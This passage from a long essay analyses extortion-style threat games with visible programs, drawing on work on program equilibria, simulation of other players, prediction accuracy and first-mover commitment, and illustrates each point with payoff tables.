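The second comparison uses the commitment game as the base game, which also raises Bob's minimax value from −10,000 to −1,000, because a machine that presses only if he refuses can't hurt him once he has paid. Alice can still carry out threats in equilibrium, but only rarely. If she binds herself with probability 1/7 and Bob refuses with probability 2/3, she averages 0 and he averages −1,000, which are exactly their minimax values. She then carries out the threat about 9.5% of the time, the highest rate possible in any equilibrium.

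A threatener who can harm the target only if the target refuses is thus much less dangerous to the target than one who might press the button anyway. That restriction has to come from what Alice's button can physically do in the base game, because visible code alone doesn't impose it.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma was easier

The folk theorem does not single out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma either. In Oesterheld's words, "almost everything can happen". Mutual defection remains a program equilibrium, and Oesterheld gave Filan an example of a lopsided equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player accepts this because the alternative is mutual defection, which has a payoff of 1.

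The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier because both players want to escape mutual defection. The game is also symmetric, so equal cooperation is an obvious goal. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a program text, and each has a reason to submit it.

Alice and Bob have no such improvement available. Without a threat, each gets 0, and no outcome of their game gives them a combined total above 0. Alice can therefore gain only if Bob loses at least as much, and carrying out her threat lowers the total. Transparency can affect whether Bob pays Alice or money is destroyed, but it can't make both of them better off than they would be without a threat.

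Kalai and colleagues accept that their equilibria require much coordination. They picture a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where no deal goes through unless both sign the same one. Without talking, they would probably fail to choose the same contract. If they can talk first, they will probably agree on one, since both gain from the sale. Bob, however, gains nothing from any contract with Alice. If they talked, he would propose one that lets him keep his money, and she would propose one that makes him pay.

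A lottery can sometimes settle that kind of disagreement. Kalai and colleagues describe two people who each want one indivisible thing, such as custody of a child, and who get nothing if both insist. If they toss a fair coin, the winner gets 3 and the loser gets 2, so each gets 2.5 on average. Alice and Bob could also toss a coin to choose between payment and no threat. This would be an equilibrium in which she gains $500 and he loses $500 on average. But the two people in the custody example need each other's agreement to get anything, while Bob only needs Alice to leave him alone. He has no more reason to regard half a ransom as fair than a whole one.

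### Can a stricter test pick one outcome?

When a game has too many equilibria, game theorists often look for a refinement, an extra condition that rules some out. A natural complaint about Tennenholtz's equilibria is that they are fragile, since an extra space in one copy is enough to turn cooperation into punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton report that the economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes made a similar criticism, that such devices cooperate only with the exact devices in the equilibrium.

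Van der Hoek and colleagues tried to compare what programs do instead of how they are written. A general test of whether two programs behave alike is unrealistic, so they used simple decision trees whose branches can depend on what the other player's tree does. The simulating and proof-searching programs described earlier serve the same purpose. Oesterheld told Filan that robustness in this literature is still an intuitive notion, not a formal solution concept. He said a game theorist who visited his conference poster had found this odd.

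Alice and Bob's equilibria don't need matching texts. The no-threat equilibrium holds however the players write "never press" and "never pay". The payment equilibrium holds if Alice submits a program that simulates Bob's once and presses unless the simulated Bob pays, while Bob submits "always pay". Alice can't do better than $1,000. If Bob instead submits a program that keeps the money one time in ten, he sometimes saves $1,000, but Alice also presses one time in ten, and his average loss rises from $1,000 to $1,810. Keeping the money more often increases his loss further.

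Pointless harm also remains an equilibrium under Cooper and colleagues' folk theorem for grounded programs with shared random numbers, since Alice's payoff of 750 and Bob's of −5,500 are both above their minimax values. Robustness makes all three equilibria more believable, but it can't be used to select one of them.

Another option is to allow only efficient outcomes, those that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. Kalai and colleagues suggest that someone might design a set of devices that produces only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. In the action game, requiring efficiency would remove every equilibrium in which Alice ever presses. But it would leave every average payment from $0 to $1,000, so it would not settle any of the players' disagreement. It also leaves open who chooses the set of devices, since Bob would prefer one in which no device can demand money.

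### Removing dominated programs

A program is weakly dominated if some other program does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against at least one. Submitting a weakly dominated program seems foolish, so a common refinement excludes such programs. This works well in an example from Kalai and colleagues, in which a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or choose an action without a lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer weakly dominates the other options, so both spouses do it and they cooperate.

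The test gives less stable results in a threat game. The table shows a program game based on the commitment game, with three programs for each player.

| | Bob always pays if threatened | Bob never pays | Bob pays only if Alice's program always binds her |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice always binds herself** | 1,000, −1,000 | −500, −10,000 | 1,000, −1,000 |
| **Alice never binds herself** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
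| **Alice binds herself only if Bob's program would pay** | 1,000, −1,000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If each player has only the first two programs, the game is the original commitment game. In that game, Bob's "never pay" is weakly dominated because refusing never does better than paying. Once it is eliminated, Alice commits and Bob pays.

If Alice also has her third program, the test eliminates her other two, because the third does at least as well as they do against both of Bob's programs. "Never pay" is no longer dominated, since it saves Bob $1,000 against this program. Bob therefore refuses to pay, and the test selects the outcome in which Alice makes no threat.

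Finally, Bob gets his third program, which does at least as well as his other two against every program Alice can submit, so the other two are eliminated. Alice's best reply is to bind herself regardless of what he does, and the test again selects payment. Each new program reversed the result and left the player who received it worse off.

With all programs allowed, the test removes none of them, at least if they play the action game and can compare texts. For any two programs *P* and *Q* that Alice might submit, Bob could submit one that pays only if it reads the exact text of *P*. Alice then gets at least $500 from *P* and at most 0 from *Q*, so *Q* does not dominate *P*. This holds even if *P* is "always press". The same argument applies to every program Bob might submit, because Alice could submit one that spares him only if it reads that program's exact text.

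### Learning and sensible responses

Perhaps the players could learn their way to one equilibrium. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replaced program texts with adjustable numbers. Each player has one number, and raising it makes that player more likely to cooperate. It also makes the other player more likely to cooperate, to a degree set by a coupling strength γ. Both players then adjust their own numbers in small steps to increase their own payoffs. In a symmetric game with two actions, starting near even odds, they move towards cooperation if γ exceeds

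(*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*),

where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone. The formula applies if the denominator is positive. For the payoffs above, the threshold is 1/3.

The action game isn't symmetric, but a similar calculation gives the players' first steps. Here a higher number makes Alice less likely to press and Bob more likely to pay. Starting from even odds, Alice always gains by raising her number. Bob gains by raising his if γ is more than 1/19, because a slightly smaller chance of losing $10,000 is then worth a slightly larger chance of paying $1,000. Below that, he moves towards keeping his money. Bob's first step therefore depends on how strongly Alice's behaviour responds to his, which the model fixes in advance but the players in a program game choose. When Todorov and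 colleagues let the players learn the coupling as well, starting from none, they did not reliably learn to cooperate.

A last, seemingly modest requirement is that a program respond sensibly to an opponent that ignores it. Filan found it rather sad that Oesterheld's grounded program cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could safely defect. Oesterheld was less sure, because the other player might have picked that program at random from a list in which each program checks how its opponent treats the program below it. Defecting against the lowest program could then lead the next one up to punish the defector.

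No program equilibrium of the commitment game satisfies both parts of the requirement, which are that Alice's program should leave alone a Bob who never pays and that Bob's should pay an Alice who always binds herself. If Bob's program meets the requirement, Alice can get $1,000 by submitting "always bind", so she must get at least that much in equilibrium. If Alice's program meets it, Bob can avoid any loss by submitting "never pay", so he must lose nothing in equilibrium. These results conflict because Alice can't gain $1,000 unless Bob loses it. In every equilibrium, then, at least one program would respond badly to some stubborn opponent. In the no-threat equilibrium, Bob's program would let Alice destroy $10,000 rather than pay her $1,000. In the payment equilibrium, Alice's program would spend $500 to punish a Bob who was never going to pay.

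## Does it help to be the only one who can predict?

So far Alice and Bob could both read each other's code. Baumann had come across an argument that when one player predicts better than the other, the worse predictor has the advantage. This is surprising because if only one player can read the other's code, that player seems bound to benefit, since he or she can do everything that was possible before and also knows more. The argument is much older than Baumann's post. The political scientist Steven Brams presented it in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983) as a puzzle about superior beings such as God.

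In the puzzle, a person plays Chicken against a being that can foresee the person's choice, and the person knows this. If the person is going to swerve, the being foresees it and drives straight on. If the person is going to drive straight on, the being foresees that too and swerves, because a crash would be worse. The person therefore drives straight on and wins. Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. Foresight hurts the being only because the person knows about it and can choose a move to get the response they want. If it were secret, the being could respond to whatever the person would have done anyway.

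To see how common the paradox is, Brams looked at games in which each player has two strategies and ranks the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. There are 78 such games, if those that differ only in the labels of players and strategies count as one. Chicken and five others are vulnerable, meaning that the person gets their best outcome and the omniscient being gets an inferior one. In two more games the being also comes off worse, but the person gets only their second-best outcome. Both of those games have an outcome that the two players would prefer, but they can't reach it because the being is omniscient.

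Brams and Kilgour (2017) point out in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* that all six vulnerable games have two pure-strategy equilibria. A player facing a perfect predictor can choose between them. Each of his strategies corresponds to one equilibrium, so he plays the strategy whose equilibrium gives him the better result.

The commitment game isn't one of the 78 games, because Alice and Bob each get 0 in two of its outcomes, but the same procedure works for it. Bob refuses if Alice is the predictor, and Alice binds herself if Bob is.

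### A disputed way out

Brams proposed to resolve the paradox with his theory of moves, in which the players' first choices only fix a starting point. They can then take turns switching strategies, thinking several moves ahead. Suppose the person has chosen to drive straight and the being to swerve. The being can switch to driving straight, which puts them on course for a crash. The person's best reply is to swerve, which gives the being its favourite outcome. If both start by swerving, neither wants to switch first, because the other would end up ahead.

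This remedy requires the players to reach the disastrous outcome and then leave it. Two governments can perhaps do so while a crisis is still building. But Bob can't get his $10,000 back once Alice has pressed the button, and she can't change her mind if the machine has no key. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games", presumably those in which each player chooses once. He adds that omniscience isn't the only divine property that is a liability in these games. The two positions seem compatible, since Brams escapes the paradox by changing the rules of play, and a threat game with irrevocable commitments doesn't allow that change.

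### Claiming nine dollars out of ten

A bargaining game shows how much a predictor can lose. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) takes the game from a 2011 post by Slepnev. Two players each write an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. One player is a human, and the other is an artificial agent that can simulate the human completely and follows updateless decision theory, a proposed theory of rational choice.

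The human doesn't know exactly how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very good predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. He writes 9 and the agent writes 1, so the agent gets only a tenth of the money despite being the better predictor.

The human gets the larger share because the agent's best reply to any number *n* below 10 is 10 − *n*. The human therefore chooses his own share, and the agent can only accept or reject what is left. He stops at 9 because if he claimed 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. If neither player could predict the other, any two numbers that add up to 10 would be an equilibrium, including an even split. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory "that increased predictive power can harm an agent".

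The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* discusses a smaller version, in which the players in effect claim $1 or $2 each and get paid only if the claims total at most $3. The post shows that the predictor needn't be perfect for the other player to gain by claiming $2. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, claiming $2 earns the other player 2*p* dollars on average, while claiming $1 always earns $1. Claiming $2 is therefore better when *p* exceeds one half.

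One reader objected under the post that the human must be a perfect predictor too, since he correctly expects the agent to write 1. He does predict the result, but he can do so without simulating the agent, because he only needs to know that it will foresee his number and choose its best response. Another reader compared him to a player who shows his number and leaves the room before the other player writes anything. A third remarked that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. A reply attributed this to the rock having nothing to lose, not to its stupidity. The human does have something to lose, so he refuses to yield only because he expects the agent to yield.

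### Putting a price on prediction

In these examples the predictor can't help foreseeing the other player's move. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, made prediction optional and gave it a price. Their simulation game starts from an ordinary base game and gives one player, the simulator, an extra action. For a cost *c*, she can learn the other player's actual action *b* and play her best response to it. Her payoff from simulating is

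*u*₁(simulate, *b*) = max *u*₁(*a*, *b*) − *c*,

where the maximum is over all her actions *a* in the base game. The other player doesn't find out whether she simulated him.

If *c* is high enough, she never simulates, and the game is the same as before. If *c* is negative, so that somebody pays her to simulate, she always does, because responding to the other player's actual action earns her at least as much as any fixed action would, and she also gets the subsidy. The other player knows that she will see his action before she chooses hers. The subsidy therefore makes him the leader, who settles on a choice first and in full view, and makes her the follower, who responds to it.

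They show the harm with a game in which each player has two actions. They call it the Commitment Game, but it is not the game Alice and Bob play. The simulator picks the row, and her payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whichever row the row player picks. She expects this, so she plays Down and gets 2, while he gets 1. If someone pays her to simulate him, he does better with Right, because she sees it and plays Up, which gives her 1 and him 2. Her payoff falls from 2 to 1, before counting the subsidy.

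If simulation is free, both outcomes are equilibria. If it has a small positive cost *c*, the original equilibrium remains, but there is also a mixed one. In the mixed equilibrium, she simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, while he plays Right with probability 1 − *c*/2. Her average payoff is then 1 − *c*/2, which is less than she got when she couldn't simulate. She is free not to simulate, but once he has chosen, simulating is worth her while, and he takes that into account when he chooses.

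### When Alice or Bob is the simulator

The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose somebody offers Alice one dollar to simulate Bob before she decides whether to bind herself. She accepts the offer no matter what she expects Bob to do, so he refuses to pay, and she leaves him alone. This is now the only equilibrium outcome. If Bob would otherwise have paid in equilibrium, the offer leaves Alice $999 worse off. If Bob is instead offered the dollar to simulate Alice, she binds herself and he pays.

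Free simulation is less decisive. Alice may then bind herself without simulating Bob first, and if he expects this, he pays. Even if she simulates him up to nine times in ten and binds herself without doing so the rest of the time, refusing costs him at least $1,000 on average, as much as paying. Her ability to predict Bob therefore protects him only if she uses it.

Making Alice pay to simulate Bob can even cause her to carry out threats. Suppose simulating costs her $50. In one equilibrium, she simulates nine times in ten and otherwise commits to the threat without simulating, while Bob refuses one time in ten. Refusing costs him $10,000 one time in ten, so he loses $1,000 on average whether he refuses or gives in. Simulating saves her $500 one time in ten, an average of $50, which equals its cost. She presses the button about 1% of the time and gains $850 on average. Before she could simulate,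 the commitment game had no equilibrium in which she ever pressed it.

Kovařík and colleagues discuss threat games only briefly, together with Chicken and similar games. They say these games have two equilibria, each favouring a different player, and a mixed equilibrium that is worse for both players than either of those. Subsidised simulation removes the mixed equilibrium and the one the simulator prefers. They conclude that this change can be bad, neutral or even good for the simulator, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

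But their description of the mixed equilibrium doesn't fit Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, each driver loses 0.1 on average in the mixed equilibrium, whereas a driver who swerves alone loses 1. A subsidised simulator ends up swerving alone, which is the worst of her three equilibria. In the commitment game, Alice loses a possible $1,000 but avoids the $500 she would lose if she bound herself and Bob refused.

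### Games in which the simulator gains

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation never leaves the simulator with less than the ordinary equilibrium value in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In one example, both players pick a number from 1 to *N*, and the simulator wins $1 if the numbers match and loses $1 if they don't. With ten numbers and no simulation, she loses 80 cents a round on average. With free simulation, she can win every round. In any zero-sum game, the other player can't benefit from his position as leader, because she has no reason to accept any outcome that is better for him. A threat game is different because carrying out a threat hurts both sides, so each player can make giving in the other's best option.

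Simulation can also help both players. In a trust game from the same paper, an investor with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI manage her savings. If the AI is honest, each side makes $25,000. If the company has told it to steal, she loses her $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, she walks away, and neither side gains or loses anything.

Now the company shares enough of the code that the investor can test the AI for $7,000. In the new equilibrium, the company instructs the AI to steal 7% of the time. The investor runs the test five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI without testing it. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. If the test were cheaper, the company would steal less, but the investor would test just as often, because her testing rate has to balance the company's temptation to steal, which wouldn't change. The investor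 benefits from being able to test the AI because the company's best commitment is to be honest, which is also good for her. Bob's best commitment, however, is to refuse, which is what Alice least wants.

Brams and Kilgour found a similar benefit in eight of the 57 two-by-two games that have no outcome both players rank first. They apply one of the eight to Iran and Israel before the nuclear agreement of 2015. In their ranking, Iran's best outcome is to build nuclear weapons and not be attacked. Its second best is not to build and not be attacked, its third is to build and be attacked, and its worst is not to build and be attacked anyway. Building is better for Iran whatever Israel does. But suppose Israel attacks only when it predicts that Iran is building. If we treat the ranks as payoffs, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, Iran does better not to build once Israel's predictions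 are more than 75% accurate. Both countries then avoid the attack.

They analyse the Cuban missile crisis in the same way and reject the usual view that it was a game of Chicken. This matters because in Chicken, good American intelligence would have given the Soviet Union a reason to keep its missiles in place. They support their ranking with statements by the Kennedy brothers but concede that nobody can verify such rankings, so the two crises are more useful as illustrations of the theory than as tests of it.

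Simulation can hurt both players if their cooperation depends on a secret. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could found a company worth 100 to each. One of them protects the profits with a four-letter password. The other could try to steal the money, but with 456,976 possible passwords she would almost certainly guess wrong and go to jail, so she doesn't try. But if she can cheaply simulate her partner, she can find out the password. He foresees this and declines to found the company. Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which the players can profit only if simulation costs something but isn't too expensive to use.

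### What the simulator sees and how she responds

These results depend on what a simulation reveals. In the 2023 model, it reveals the other player's exact action, even if that action was chosen at random. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, studied a simulator who learns only the probabilities. In their version of the trust game, an honest AI earns each side $20,000, theft costs the investor $100,000, and a test costs $2,000. The company can lower its AI's probability of acting honestly to about 83%, where trusting it earns the investor nothing on average. She would then never recover the price of the test, so she doesn't buy it, and the outcome is the same as without simulation.

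Simulation helps again if the investor can also trust the AI partially, which earns her $10,000 if it is honest and loses her $25,000 if it steals. If the chance that the AI is honest falls below about 88%, she switches from full to partial trust, which costs the company money. At 88%, full trust earns her almost $6,000 on average, enough to pay for the test.

In the commitment game, this kind of uncertainty helps whoever leads. Suppose Bob refuses with a probability just above 2/3. Alice leaves him alone if she knows only that probability. If she can foresee his exact choice, she binds herself only when he will pay, and he loses about $330 on average, so he has to refuse every time to be safe. The same applies when Alice leads with a machine that presses the button after a refusal with a probability just above 1/10. Bob always pays if he knows only the odds, but pays only about one time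 in ten if he can foresee what the machine will do.

Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulator always plays her best response to what she sees, so she never carries out a threat that isn't worth her while, and Alice never binds herself if Bob will refuse. This assumption largely determines the result in threat games, because it makes the simulator a follower. They acknowledge that it limits how widely their results apply. They also assume that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real game, and that its code is genuine. If Bob could show Alice one program and run another, she couldn't rely on a refusal in the code he showed her.

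### How accurate the prediction has to be

Real predictions are rarely perfect. Suppose Alice predicts Bob's policy correctly with probability *p*, whatever that policy is, and binds herself only if she predicts that he will pay. Bob knows this when he chooses his policy. If his policy is to refuse, there is a 1 − *p* chance that she mistakes him for someone who pays, so he loses 10,000(1 − *p*) dollars on average. If his policy is to pay, she predicts this with probability *p*, so he loses 1,000*p* dollars on average. Refusing is better for him when *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

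| Alice's accuracy | Bob's better policy | Bob's average result | Alice's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Pay | −500 | +500 |
| 90% | Pay | −900 | +900 |
| 92% | Refuse | −800 | −40 |
| 99% | Refuse | −100 | −5 |
| 100% | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Alice gains from better predictions up to the threshold, because she misses fewer chances to threaten a Bob who would pay. Improving from 90% to 92% takes her past the threshold and costs her $940. Beyond it, more accuracy helps both of them, because she threatens him by mistake less often.

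Now suppose that Bob predicts Alice. Alice can bind herself to her threat, or she can bluff by making the demand with no intention of pressing the button. Bob pays only if he predicts that the demand is binding, and he is right with probability *p*. Alice gets 1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*) dollars on average if she binds herself and 1,000(1 − *p*) if she bluffs, so binding is better for her when *p* exceeds 0.6.

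| Bob's accuracy | Alice's better choice | Alice's average result | Bob's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Bluff | +500 | −500 |
| 59% | Bluff | +410 | −410 |
| 61% | Bind herself | +415 | −4,510 |
| 90% | Bind herself | +850 | −1,900 |
| 100% | Bind herself | +1,000 | −1,000 |

Bob's ability to spot bluffs protects him only while he is bad at it. Once he is good enough to make bluffing unprofitable for Alice, she switches to real threats, and each mistake he still makes costs him $10,000. Even if he predicts perfectly, he ends up worse off than when he guessed by tossing a coin.

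Both thresholds follow from a general formula in Brams and Kilgour. One player chooses between *X* and *Y*, and the other tries to predict the choice. Let Δ₁ be how much more *Y* yields than *X* after a wrong prediction, and let Δ₂ be how much more *X* yields than *Y* after a correct one. If both numbers are positive, *X* is better when the prediction accuracy exceeds Δ₁/(Δ₁ + Δ₂). For Bob's choice between refusing and paying, the threshold is 10,000/11,000. For Alice's choice between binding herself and bluffing, it is 1,500/2,500.

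### When being predictable doesn't help

Alice can keep Bob paying by lowering her demand. He prefers to pay as long as the demand is below 10,000(1 − *p*)/*p* dollars. At 90% accuracy she can ask for up to $1,111, at 99% for about $101, and at 99.9% for about $10. Bob pays because her mistakes make refusing dangerous, so a nearly perfect predictor can still extort him, but only for small sums.

The kind of mistake Alice makes also matters. Suppose she recognises every Bob who would pay but mistakes a refuser for a payer 12% of the time. Refusing then costs Bob $1,200 on average, so he pays the $1,000. If she instead only mistook payers for refusers, refusing would cost him nothing.

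Bob must also choose his policy with Alice's prediction in mind. If he waits for the demand and then compares $1,000 with $10,000, he will pay, and she can foresee that as easily as a refusal. A target who decides this way gives the predictor the full advantage one would intuitively expect her to have. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational target can decide any other way.

Finally, the predictor has to act on her forecast, and if it is imperfect, she may have good reason not to. Suppose Alice is convinced that Bob's policy is to pay, and her 99% accurate forecast is "refuse". She will assume this is one of the 1% of cases in which the forecast is wrong, and bind herself anyway. If Bob expects her to reason like this, his policy can't influence her, so he does best to pay, which makes her conviction correct. The equilibrium in which he pays therefore exists at every accuracy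 below 100%. The tables above exclude it by assuming that Alice always follows her forecast.

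## Who gains when both sides can predict?

When only one player can predict, the other can settle on a choice and leave the predictor to adapt. If Alice and Bob can both predict, each wants the other to adapt. Suppose each can submit either an unresponsive or a responsive program in the commitment game. Alice's unresponsive program always binds her to the threat, while her responsive one binds her only if it finds that Bob will pay. Bob's unresponsive program always refuses, while his responsive one pays only if it finds that Alice will bind herself.

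| | Bob ignores Alice's code and refuses | Bob responds to Alice's code |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice ignores Bob's code and binds herself** | −500, −10,000 | 1,000, −1,000 |
| **Alice responds to Bob's code** | 0, 0 | ? |

Three of the cells are familiar. Two unresponsive programs end in a carried-out threat, and if only one program responds, its owner gives way.

In the last cell, she binds herself if he will pay, and he pays if she will bind herself. This description fits two results equally well, one where she binds herself and he pays, and one where she leaves him alone and he would have refused. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes the same ambiguity in a game where players read each other's written strategies and then decide whether to share money. If two players each share only with someone who would share with them, they may both share or both take everything,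 and no finite chain of reasoning determines which.

In some games, the players can't both predict each other correctly. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) imagines two robots with visible programs playing ampeh, a Ghanaian children's game in which each player jumps onto one foot. One player tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid this. If both robots predicted each other in time, one would match and the other would prevent the match, which is impossible. At least one of them must therefore fail to predict the other, even though it can read the other's whole program. Alice's and Bob's responsive programs, by contrast, could both predict correctly, but there are two different pairs of correct predictions.

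Something besides prediction must therefore determine the outcome in the last cell. It might be the programs' default actions, which determined the outcome for the proof-searching programs, or a rule in the system that runs the programs.

### Filling the last cell

Suppose first that the rule favours Bob, so that two responsive programs end in no threat and the last cell is 0, 0. Bob then does at least as well with his responsive program whatever Alice submits. He loses $1,000 instead of $10,000 if she ignores his code, and nothing if she responds to it. But if Alice expects him to submit that program, she gets $1,000 by ignoring his code and nothing by responding to it, so she ignores it and he pays her the $1,000.

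If the rule instead favours Alice, the last cell becomes 1,000, −1,000, and her responsive program is the safe choice. It earns as much as her other program against a responsive Bob and saves her $500 against a stubborn one. If Bob expects her to choose it, he loses $1,000 by responding and nothing by ignoring her code, so he ignores it and she does not threaten him.

A rule that favours one player thus gives the other a reason to ignore the code. No other rule avoids this problem. Both players would be content with responsive programs only if Alice got at least $1,000 in the last cell and Bob lost nothing, but no outcome of their game gives them a combined total above zero.

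An even compromise has its own drawback, because it turns the choice between programs into a game of Chicken. If two responsive programs toss a fair coin between payment and no threat, the last cell averages 500, −500. Each player then wants to look at the other's code only if the other is ignoring theirs. In the game's third equilibrium, Alice ignores Bob's code one time in 19 and Bob ignores hers half the time, so she carries out the threat in about 2.6% of games.

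Two equilibria exist under all three rules. In one, Alice ignores Bob's code and he pays, and in the other, Bob ignores Alice's code and she doesn't threaten him. The rule affects only how robust each equilibrium is. When it favours Bob, for example, refusing outright gets him no more in the no-threat equilibrium than his responsive program would, and it would cost him an extra $9,000 if Alice turned out to be stubborn.

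The argument covers only these four programs. If all programs are allowed, every program does best against some opponent, as the earlier discussion of dominated programs showed. A program might also respond to some kinds of code and ignore others. Even so, the small table shows why better prediction doesn't determine who wins. If Alice gets better at reading Bob's code, she can learn more about him, but she can also choose to ignore it.

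### Declining to look

A reader commenting under *Research priorities for preventing threats* pointed out that a threatener can decline to read the target's code. Does this defeat the target's commitment to refuse?

The outcome depends on why Bob refuses. If he refuses only because he expects his refusal to deter Alice, he loses that reason once he learns that she won't look, and he pays. If his program refuses no matter what hers contains, it also refuses an Alice who doesn't look, and her decision costs her $500 and him $10,000. The players could add clauses, so that Bob refuses even threateners who ignore refusals, and Alice threatens even targets who refuse such threateners. These clauses change nothing, because a policy that ignores the other player's code already covers those cases.

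Alice's program could read Bob's as long as it did nothing with the information. But not reading it helps when she might otherwise change her mind, because she doesn't find out whether Bob will refuse. If she found out that he would refuse and could still withdraw, she would save $500 by withdrawing. Bob can foresee this, which gives him a reason to refuse.

Refusing only some of the time has the same weakness. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) discusses a popular proposal that agents should make fair demands and reject unfair ones with a probability that depends on how unfair they are. Bob could follow it by refusing slightly more than two thirds of the time, just enough to make Alice's threat unprofitable. Alice leaves him alone if she takes his policy into account. Otherwise, she carries out the threat about two times in three,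 and he loses about $7,000 on average.

DiGiovanni objects that the proposal assumes the other agent will choose her policy in response to yours. You aren't choosing yours in response to hers, because you don't want her to exploit you, so you can't be very sure that she isn't reasoning the same way.

Gibbard similarly argues that in Chicken, both drivers go straight and die if each reasons as though he were choosing first and the other would see his choice and respond. He attributes the mistake to confusing two similar sentences. A driver may be entitled to think, "If I'm going to drive straight on, my opponent expects it", because he thinks both of them will work out what is rational. It doesn't follow that if he *were* to drive straight on, his opponent would have expected it. In the commitment game, Bob's refusal deters Alice only if she would have expected it were he to refuse, which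 is false if she ignores his code.

Ignoring an opponent's code can also help when attempts to analyse it are likely to fail. Glass reports that in a 2013 tournament between programs that received each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly, because attempts to analyse opponents had gone so badly. The result shows how hard it is to read an arbitrary program, but it is not evidence that stubbornness wins between programs that read each other well.

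### If somebody commits first

One way to avoid the clash is to assume that the players commit in a fixed order. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies commitments that depend on what later players do, such as a kidnapper's promise to free a hostage if the family pays and to hurt him if it doesn't. It defines an extortion as a set of commitments in which each player's commitment is the best available, given those that earlier players have made, so the term can also cover a harmless agreement.

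They give a procedure for finding the first player's best commitment in a two-player game:

1. Pick the outcome that the first player likes best, and promise to play the first player's part of it if the other player cooperates.
2. For every other action the second player might take, threaten the response that hurts that player most.
3. If the threats are harsh enough to make the second player cooperate, stop. Otherwise, try the first player's next-best outcome.

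In Alice and Bob's action game, this procedure gives whoever commits first their favourite outcome. Alice's favourite outcome is that Bob pays and she doesn't press the button. If she commits first, her harshest response to a refusal is to press, so he prefers to pay. Bob's favourite outcome is that he keeps his money and she doesn't press. If he commits first, his harshest response to pressing is to keep the money anyway, which leaves her $500 poorer. His best commitment is therefore never to pay.

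Harrenstein and colleagues prove that committing first never hurts in a two-player game if the commitment can depend on the other player's action. An unconditional commitment can hurt. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who visibly commits to rock loses to paper, but one who visibly commits to playing whatever beats the opponent's choice always wins.

The result fails with three players. In the counterexample, two players have identical interests and the third wants something different. One of the two allies gets a payoff of only 1 if he commits first, because he has little power to threaten the third player. If his ally commits first and he commits last, the ally can make an effective threat, and both allies get 2.

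With visible programs, a commitment can depend on the other player's commitment, not just on his action. According to Harrenstein and colleagues, this can give the first player more power than before only when there are three or more players.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies such commitments in smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that their creators can no longer change or stop. The paper's example is Britain's letters of last resort, in which a new prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. In the paper's version, enemy spies can read the letter, and the enemy has already ordered its submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must either order retaliation and bring on an attack, or forbid it and leave the country defenceless.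 If Britain had committed first, it could have put the enemy in the same position.

The enemy in this story ignores Britain's commitment and also punishes Britain for making it. A smart contract could do this without deeply analyzing other programs. Landis and Schwartzbach note that it could demand that the other player deploy one exact contract and carry out the threat if he deploys anything else.

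They also ask whether someone can deter a threat by threatening the threatener. In their three-player example, one player threatens a second, and a third wants to stop it. If the third commits before the threatener does, she can promise a response that makes the threat backfire, and the threatener gives up. If she commits last, she has to choose that response after the threat is already in place, and it would make her worse off too. Nobody expects her to do it, so the threat works. An ally who wants to protect Bob would likewise have to commit before Alice does.

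Not every game rewards the first committer in this way. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They compare two published systems for holding a buyer's money until the goods arrive. In one, a seller who commits first can make the buyer falsely complain about goods that did arrive and so lose a deposit, while the other system resists this attack. Alice and Bob's action game isn't resilient, because a commitment by Alice changes its outcome from no threat to payment.

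Harrenstein and colleagues take the order of commitment as given by the circumstances, and Landis and Schwartzbach note that it is sometimes random, but neither paper explains where it comes from. Players who could both commit at any time are fighting over that order.

### Racing to commit

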